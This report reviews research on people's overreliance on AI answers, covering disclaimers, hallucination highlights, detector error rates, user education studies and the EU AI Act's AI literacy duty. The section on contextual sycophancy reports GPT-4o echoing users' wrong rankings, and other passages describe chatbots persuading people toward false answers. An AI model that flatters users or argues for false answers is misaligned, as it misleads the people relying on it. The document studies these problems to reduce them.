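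Reminding users to check AI answers may not make them do it. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, asked 1,417 people in Germany whether they would verify AI search results about the 2024 European elections. Reminders did not make them more likely to say they would, and could even reduce scrutiny. Highly credible sources made them less likely to verify. Perhaps people take a reminder or a credible source as a sign that the provider is careful.

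### Disclaimers and highlights compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured effects on both overreliance and underreliance. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers varied whether the advice was good or bad and showed it in one of four forms:

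- the advice alone;
- the advice with a disclaimer asking people to verify it;
- the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink;
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

The table shows results for the logic questions, using only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is the share of right advice people accepted minus the share of wrong advice they accepted, in percentage points.

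| | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 14 |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 42% | 21 |

Highlighting and unstated answers reduced overreliance most, but people also rejected more right advice with them, though these increases in underreliance were not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of error. It was also the only measure that significantly improved the ratio of accepted right advice to accepted wrong advice (p = .04), but Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind, so a single result at that level is weak evidence.

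The disclaimer did little to help people tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice on the jar task. Without a disclaimer, people accepted 80% of helpful advice and 61% of unhelpful advice, where accepting means moving more than halfway towards the advice. With one, they accepted 74% and 53%, so the gap grew only from 19 to 21 points. When people had to finish the calculation themselves to get the suggested number, they accepted 45% of both kinds.

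The highlighting software turned a word red if it contained a token to which GPT-4o had given a probability below about 37%. This method has a basic weakness, because the probability can be low when the model is unsure of the wording rather than the fact. Participants saw what the colours meant but not how the software chose them. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

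People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had decided correctly. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they decided correctly. The disclaimer also helped a little with this, because people who saw it gained less confidence from accepting wrong advice than from accepting right advice.

### Less trust without less reliance

Users' trust can fall without any visible change in what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. The tool marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer omits.

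They tested it with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, who edited two drafts that a language model had written about Mars missions. For one draft they had PaperTrail, and for the other an ordinary chatbot with links to passages in the papers. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived the editing:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ length of the longer version)

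The measure ignores common words such as "the" and treats different forms of a word as the same word. If a draft has 200 words left after this and somebody replaces 50 of them, the reliance score is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75.

| | Ordinary links | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
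| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |

The participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in a time-limited session left them too little attention for editing. This is plausible, since the guideline was 20 minutes per draft and the four papers were 11 to 16 pages each.

However, the reliance score doesn't measure whether people made the right edits. Deleting a false sentence lowers it as much as deleting a true one of the same length, and correcting a wrong number hardly changes it. The participants could therefore have corrected more errors with PaperTrail without affecting the score. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing.

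The Penn State experiment on conversational chatbots, Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, also tested ways to encourage checking. It had 477 people put a question to what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before they could continue, some could choose to click it, and some had neither the icon nor the button.

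According to McVerry, the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half of those offered the button clicked it. They may have been more sceptical from the start, so the check may not fully explain their lower trust. Because every answer was false, the experiment couldn't test whether the button would help people accept true ones.

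### Highlights that are right and highlights that are wrong

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested highlights from an actual detector. Twelve people read a chatbot's answers about a fictional company and took a short quiz on what the company's documents said. They could open the documents to check. The answers came with one of four displays:

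| Display | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlight clearly helped, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, although they were no more accurate with it than with the other two. They opened the documents less often with it, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 for colours alone. The evidence for this difference is weak, but the difference fits the earlier finding that explanations make people feel an answer needs less checking.

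The detector, GPT-5, was unusually accurate. The results imply that it flagged all 104 planted false or unsupported sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. GPT-5 had also written the answers. A company whose detector catches a quarter of naturally occurring errors should expect a much smaller benefit.

Kamei and colleagues then tested the effect of wrong highlights by giving the same people 20 new answers and deliberately reversing the detector's labels on ten of them. Participants got 78.6% of the quiz questions right for those ten, compared with 90.0% for the other ten. The lower score is close to the 78.1% for no highlights, which suggests that wrong highlights removed the benefit but did little further harm.

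This is tentative. The two sets of ten answers may have differed in difficulty, and everyone saw them at the end, when they may have been tired. Reversing the labels also both marked sound sentences and left false ones unmarked, so the test doesn't show which mistake did more harm.

### Errors without a flag

When a system marks some answers, people may assume that the unmarked ones are right. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacious text on web pages, raised the same concern about its highlights. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may think software has checked every unmarked passage. The risk is greatest with detectors that look for inconsistent answers, because they don't mark an error that the model repeats.

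Neither work measured how much credibility an unflagged hallucination gains, but arithmetic shows how much it should gain. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers with 500 hallucinations, the smaller Lynx's error rates on natural errors would leave 378 hallucinations among 9,249 unflagged answers. The hallucination rate would fall only from 5% of all answers to 4.1% of unflagged ones, so a missing flag is hardly a reason to trust an answer more. With o4-mini's error rates, it would fall to 1.5%.

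Suppose users normally check 30% of answers at random and find every error in those they check. The table shows how Lynx's flags would change the outcome if users checked every flagged answer.

| | Answers checked | Errors found | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 3,000 | 150 | 350 |
| Flags, and users still check 30% of unflagged answers | 3,526 | 235 | 265 |
| Flags, and users stop checking unflagged answers | 751 | 122 | 378 |

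In the last row, users accept more errors than they would without a detector, although they do only a quarter as much checking. The flags reduce overreliance only if users keep checking some unflagged answers.

### False alarms

False alarms could have the opposite effect and teach people to ignore flags, which researchers call alarm fatigue. In the same example, only 16% of Lynx's flags are correct. If false alarms occur at random, about one user in six would see at least ten false alarms before the first correct flag.

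*HILL* (2024) describes an early interface that flagged possible hallucinations in ChatGPT's answers. On questions that the supplied text could not answer, it flagged correct responses more often than wrong ones, so users who followed the flags would have doubted the right answers more than the wrong ones.

Ignoring unreliable flags is sometimes reasonable, because not every possible error is worth the time it takes to check. Still, if 16% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, a flagged answer is more than three times as likely to be wrong as the average answer. A lawyer should therefore check every flagged citation, while somebody asking about a film might sensibly ignore the flag.

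There is little direct evidence on how quickly people stop responding to warnings. Bo and colleagues raise alarm fatigue as a possible problem for their disclaimer, but each participant answered only four questions. In the test with reversed labels, people opened the documents slightly more often than with accurate highlights, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). They may have noticed that something was wrong and checked for themselves. A few dozen answers in a paid experiment are weak evidence of how an office worker would respond after months of false alarms.

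### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A different approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Examples from medicine and aviation include checklists and a "diagnostic time-out", a pause in which a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis. Chatbot software might delay the answer, ask the user for a reason to doubt it, or require the user to answer the question first.

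*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that people accept fewer wrong suggestions when they have to consider why the AI might be wrong. But people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, so a company that wants users to enjoy its chatbot has little reason to add them.

Answering first gives users something to compare with the AI's answer, which many participants in the film experiments lacked. Bo and colleagues required everyone to answer first because they expected people to rely on the advice too much otherwise. Even so, participants who saw the advice alone accepted 56% of the wrong advice on logic questions. They had often started with a wrong answer, so disagreement with the AI was a poor guide to which answer was right.

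The study also found that when the advice on the jars left out the final calculation, people spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to their first attempt, as they did on plain advice. They accepted less of the unhelpful advice, but also less of the helpful advice, perhaps because finishing the calculation didn't seem worth the effort.

For someone who asks a chatbot fifty questions a day, pausing for half a minute to think before seeing each answer adds 25 minutes. Pausing only before flagged answers would save most of that time. In the Lynx example, users would pause before 751 of 10,000 answers, but there would be no pause before the 378 hallucinations that Lynx missed.

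## Whether educating users reduces overreliance

Education tries to prepare users before they see an answer, while warnings and highlights appear with the answer. It also needs no detector. Its usual aim is AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and using that knowledge to judge their outputs. Researchers have tested lessons ranging from a few sentences of advice to 20 hours of training.

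Educating users, like showing them a disclaimer, may only make them more suspicious of every answer. The most informative studies therefore measure how often users accept correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice, but few studies of user education do this.

### Telling people to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a very short lesson on 131 people in four experiments. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated pictures. They did this alone in one session and with advice from a supposed AI in another. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then became much worse for a while before recovering.

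All participants were told that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. One group was also told that its errors could be obvious to humans, and was advised to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's counts. Because there were only two categories, anyone who rejected wrong advice gave the right answer.

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap (points) | Images sorted correctly |
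|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 85.9% | 46.0% | 39.8 | 79.4% |
| Told to be sceptical | 85.1% | 44.2% | 40.9 | 79.2% |

The instruction made almost no difference. Both groups did about as well as they would have by copying every suggestion, which would have made them right 80% of the time.

The researchers' main measure was d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which describes how well a person tells two categories apart:

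d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

Here *h* is the share of fake images the person calls fake, *f* is the share of real images the person calls fake, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Somebody who labels 84% of the fake images and 16% of the real ones as fake has a d′ of about 2, while somebody who guesses has a d′ of 0.

Advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the sceptical group. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice, and incorrect advice may have harmed them slightly less. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction reduced overreliance a little at most and increased underreliance. Only one of the four experiments showed the benefit they had expected.

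Vicente and Matute (2026) had more success in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Their participants played clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. In one experiment with 175 students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but students who were told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions.

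In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases made people less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistake after its help ended. A third experiment added a group that worked without AI. People who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning only partly undid the harm.

The two studies' results may differ because of their tasks. A suspicious person could find the AI's error by looking closely at the tissue to see which colour was more common, but may still not know whether the AI is wrong about a realistic fake face.

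### Texts that take a few minutes

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian pupils in their last year of school a text about ChatGPT. The text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word and sounds confident even when it is wrong, advised pupils on how to write prompts, and showed screenshots of hallucinations and logical errors. Pupils read it for 4.3 minutes on average. A control group read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good at.

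All 36 pupils then worked on eight mathematical puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong. Pupils could adopt ChatGPT's answer or choose from four others.

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text (19 pupils) | 63.2% | 36.8% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| Introduction only (17 pupils) | 80.9% | 19.1% | 55.9% | 25.0 |

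The pupils who read the full text accepted somewhat less wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected almost twice as much right advice, and that difference was significant (p = .025). The gap between the two acceptance rates was therefore smaller for the taught group:

63.2 − 48.7 = 14.5 points with the full text, and 80.9 − 55.9 = 25.0 points without it

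Pupils who took the lesson correctly accepted or rejected ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% in the control group. By this measure, the lesson made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

The sample is too small to show that the lesson did harm. The 10.5-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of roughly 12 points, assuming a pupil's acceptance of right advice is unrelated to their acceptance of wrong advice. The effect on overreliance is also uncertain, as the study's averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The study would have needed about 250 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 7 points.

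Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made participants averse to ChatGPT in general, because general aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But participants in this sample did accept wrong advice less often, and given the uncertainty, the true drop could be as large as the drop for right advice. General aversion therefore remains a plausible explanation.

Pupils missed some errors that they could have found without any knowledge of AI. In one solution, ChatGPT gave an object's weight as −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted the answer. The text didn't make pupils spend longer on their decisions. Pupils who took longer over advice tended to accept less of it, whether it was right or wrong.

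Pupils couldn't use some of the text's tips in this test. For example, the text advised readers to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, but the pupils had only a screenshot. Even with a live chatbot, repeating a question helps catch only errors that vary from one answer to the next.

Two earlier experiments with short texts had better results, according to Puppart and Aru's summary. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data, and this significantly reduced overreliance. In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI* (2023), Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. If that result holds up, their readers got better at telling right advice from wrong.

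Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. The content of the warning may also matter. Chiang and Yin's warning described when to doubt the AI, so readers had a reason to treat some recommendations differently from others. Puppart and Aru's warned that ChatGPT's mistakes can be unpredictable, which is true of many chatbot errors but does little to help a reader decide which of eight solutions to reject.

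### Lessons on what to ask and how to ask it

Users can also avoid some errors by not asking a chatbot certain questions. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* reports a 2025 trial of brief health lessons, with 592 Australian adults in the analysis. The participants had no university education and had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. One group watched an animation, another saw a set of images and a third received neither.

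Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions. For higher-risk questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, the average rating was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. For lower-risk questions, the lessons made no difference.

This is a good pattern, because people became more careful only where an error could do more harm. But the trial measured intentions, which people don't always act on, and it didn't test whether participants would recognise a false answer if they did ask. Both lessons lowered trust in ChatGPT's responses, but that is also weak evidence about the errors people accept.

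A user's wording can also lead a chatbot into error. Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether training could teach people to prevent this. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items for survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. They did this for two scenarios before the training and two after.

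All 60 participants watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general tips for writing clear requests. The other 32 learned how to keep their own assumptions out of a request, ask the model for criticism and demand evidence.

With the specialised training, the odds that GPT-4o repeated a user's wrong item at the same place in the ranking were about a quarter as high as without it (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But GPT-4o still carried over about as many of the user's wrong items, just in different places, and the participants' final rankings were no more accurate.

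Some of the improvement may also be a return to a more typical level. The specialised group started with more agreement than the control group on a related measure, how closely GPT-4o's order of the wrong items matched the user's, so its agreement had further to fall. Everyone had also watched the general video, so the experiment measured only what the specialised tips added to it.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more active lesson, a tutorial in which people act as a language model being trained. The 141 people who took it rated their own AI literacy higher than the 133 people in a control group (55.2 against 51.4). Trust fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because the control group's material also discussed AI's limits. Neither result shows that the tutorial would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers. A tutorial can easily make people feel better informed,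 and Puppart and Aru's pupils also felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works.

### A two-hour workshop

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer lesson with much more practice. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. They discussed faulty answers as a class, then worked in small groups. Each group received a task and a draft request, predicted whether the request would produce a good answer, sent it to a model and checked the result. If the answer was poor, they rewrote the request or asked a follow-up question.

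Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, which the pupils could use or replace with their own. Three of the suggestions were good, and three left out information that the chatbot needed, but the pupils didn't know this. The study compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
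|---|---|---|
| Used a weak request | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a good request | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a weak request | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest result is that, after using a weak request, workshop pupils were about twice as likely as the control group to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. Workshop pupils who did this more often also tended to write better final answers. The control group showed no such link, so the workshop may have taught pupils to ask more useful questions as well as more questions.

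It is less clear that the workshop helped pupils tell weak requests from good ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22.9 points for the workshop group and 12.5 points for the control group, and d′ was 0.53 and 0.28 respectively (p = .15 for d′). Neither difference was statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem.

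Teaching users to ask a second question when they doubt an answer could reduce overreliance, even if it doesn't make them better at spotting errors. In the search-button experiment described earlier, far fewer people checked under certain conditions than said they did.

Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils individually at random because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. Their analysis also treats pupils in the same class as independent. Classmates share teachers and lessons, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values indicate. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker on average, their absence would have raised the group's average score.

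The study also didn't test whether pupils could check facts, because Clerc and colleagues explicitly left verification with outside sources out of both the workshop's aims and the test. A weak request usually produced a vague or incomplete answer, which a pupil could recognise by comparing it with the problem on paper. That comparison wouldn't reveal an invented date or citation, and asking the same chatbot a follow-up question may only produce a defence of it.

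The pupils filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to AI, their knowledge of its limits and how they monitored their own thinking. Their answers did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot, and the correlation between the AI questionnaire and the final score was 0.01. Researchers who measure AI literacy only by asking people about it may therefore learn very little about overreliance.

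### Twenty hours of training for physicians

The longest training was a 20-hour course for physicians in Pakistan, which covered what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed the course each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ordinary medical references and advice from GPT-4o.

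Half of the physicians had access to error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the advice for three of the six cases. Reviewers then scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice the physician had received.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
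| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases in which they appeared, the loss in those cases must have been about twice the average:

14.0 × 6/3 = 28 points

The true figure could differ, because a physician who noticed one error may have become more suspicious of the rest. Consulting the advice was voluntary, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The flawed advice could not have misled physicians who never opened it, so the loss among those who read it was probably larger than the average.

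The physicians in this trial were experts in the subject, had completed a long course and could look things up, but errors in the advice still made their diagnoses much worse.

It does not show that the training was useless, because every physician in both groups had taken the course. To measure the effect of training, the researchers would have needed untrained physicians with the same two kinds of advice:

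effect of training on the harm = loss among untrained physicians − loss among trained physicians

The trial measured only how much flawed advice lowered the performance of trained physicians, which was 14 points. If the same advice would have lowered untrained physicians' performance by 25 points, the course prevented 11 points of harm. If it would have lowered it by 14, the course did not make physicians any less vulnerable. The later trial of a traffic light has the same limit, since all of its physicians were trained too, but it does suggest that trained physicians can benefit from further help.

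A study of medical students also lacks an untrained comparison group. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 of them, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They apparently noticed that it had changed their minds, but couldn't reliably tell whether the change was an improvement. The chatbot helped most of those whose accuracy changed, so teaching students to ignore it would have lowered their average accuracy. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers review such cases with students afterwards, which would show them when the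 chatbot had misled them.

### Knowledge and overconfidence

Surveys and observational studies also provide evidence on AI literacy by comparing people who already know a lot about AI with people who don't. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in which people with more background knowledge of AI tended to show less overreliance and less underreliance. They also cite Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who studied how clinicians chose treatments. Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were extremely familiar with it. Agreeing with the AI isn't always a mistake, though, so that figure alone doesn't measure overreliance.

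Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a Finnish-led study whose results suggest the opposite. In two experiments, about 500 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, half of them using ChatGPT. Those who used it did better but overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers offered extra pay for accurate estimates. People who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their performance more.

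This doesn't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. If people rated their own AI literacy, as the university's description implies, those who overrated it may also have overestimated their score. The finding is also about how people estimated a score, not how many wrong answers they accepted.

Still, overconfidence gives people less reason to check. Most participants sent ChatGPT only one request per question, and they often copied the question in and accepted the result.

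Overconfidence can also lead to underreliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. The two findings are compatible because this study concerns confidence in one's own ability, not in using AI. People who are too sure of what they can do with ChatGPT may still accept bad answers, and a course that only builds confidence in using AI could make this worse.

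### Practice on real errors with feedback

Most of these lessons tell people that AI makes mistakes. Many people know this already, as the survey of German speakers showed. They may still lack practice in judging particular answers and finding out whether they were right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested the effect of such feedback in four experiments (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each and gave a new answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others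 never did.

| | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been right | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad adviser within a few conversations, but only when they got feedback. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time still persuaded them about half the time. The questions were hard enough that students in an earlier test got only 47% right, slightly below chance, so participants had little knowledge of their own to judge the chatbot by.

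However, feedback taught people which chatbot to trust rather than how to recognise a wrong answer. In the first experiment, the chatbot argued for a false answer in many of the final conversations, however accurate it had been before. People had learned to trust a chatbot with a perfect record, and it still moved their confidence about 46 points towards a false answer, almost the same as its average effect across true and false answers (45 points).

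This matters for current chatbots, which are right most of the time. Users who get feedback on a chatbot's answers will learn this. That helps them choose between two chatbots, but it also makes them more likely to accept the occasional error.

To recognise individual errors, people need some sign that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Learning to Trust* (2026) showed participants the AI's stated confidence in each answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. Over repeated trials, their judgements became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

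Feedback can help users even if the AI's stated confidence is misleading. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and 40% of the time when it reports 70%. A person who sees enough results can learn to read "90%" as 70% and "70%" as 40%. Ordinary chatbots seldom show confidence scores, so a course would have to teach people to use other signs, such as contradictions within an explanation or a source that doesn't support the claim.

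Feedback doesn't always change what people do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes three ways it can fail: people may not change their stated belief about the AI, may change it too little, or may change it but keep relying on the AI as before. Early feedback may also create an impression that later results hardly change. A teacher who only asks students whether they now trust chatbots less would miss those who say yes but rely on chatbots as much as before.

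Users get feedback slowly from everyday use. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a user who checks 20 answers has a 36% chance of finding no errors (0.95²⁰), and would need to check about 200 to find ten. A course can provide feedback faster by collecting wrong answers in advance and showing them alongside right ones.

Such a course has to tell students how rare errors are, because warning signs, like a detector's flags, become less reliable as errors become rarer. A sign might appear in half of wrong answers and a tenth of right ones. If half of the answers used in class are wrong, an answer with the sign is wrong 83% of the time. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, an answer with the sign is wrong only 21% of the time. A student who learned to reject every answer with the sign would do well in class but would later reject about four right answers for each wrong one. It would be better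 to teach students to check answers with the sign.

The studies favour practice over explanation, but only moderately. The workshop, which let pupils test their predictions, changed what they did. Puppart and Aru's text, which explained AI's limits, changed decisions that should have stayed the same. But the workshop was about 28 times as long, and the two studies measured different outcomes. A fair comparison would give one group an explanation of AI's limits and another practice with feedback for the same length of time, then test both on a new mix of right and wrong answers, preferably some weeks later. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after only two days.

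Courses also need regular updates. Puppart and Aru's text used examples of ChatGPT failing at simple logic and arithmetic, which current models do much less often. Someone who learned to look for those mistakes would now doubt many correct calculations, and might miss a plausible but wrong description of a real source.

### The duty to train staff in the European Union

Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required organisations to support AI literacy since February 2025. It covers providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use them in their work, such as a law firm that gives its staff a chatbot.

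The original version required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with measures to encourage AI literacy, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, instead agreed on a weaker duty. They adopted it in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

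Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. They must consider these users' knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use AI, and the people it affects. But the article now states that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guidance, *AI literacy*, says organisations may provide training through self-study, workshops or longer courses, and may run it internally. They don't need a standard course, an outside certificate or a special AI officer. The regulator recommends keeping records and evaluating the training regularly. It warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

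The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, its guidance on the earlier version of the rule, said that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient. The new version requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. It also requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

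Article 4 does not require organisations to show that their training reduces overreliance. A company could meet the duty with a course that teaches staff how language models work but leaves them accepting as many wrong answers as before. To check whether the course reduces overreliance, the company could give staff a mix of right and wrong answers from its own chatbot before and after, and count how many of each they accept. A staff survey would be cheaper, but the French pupils' questionnaires suggest that it would be a poor measure of behaviour.

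The duty also doesn't cover most private use. The text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* exempts people from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Article 4 requires training only for people who work with AI on an organisation's behalf, so a chatbot's provider must support the AI literacy of its own staff but not of customers who ask the chatbot about their health at home.
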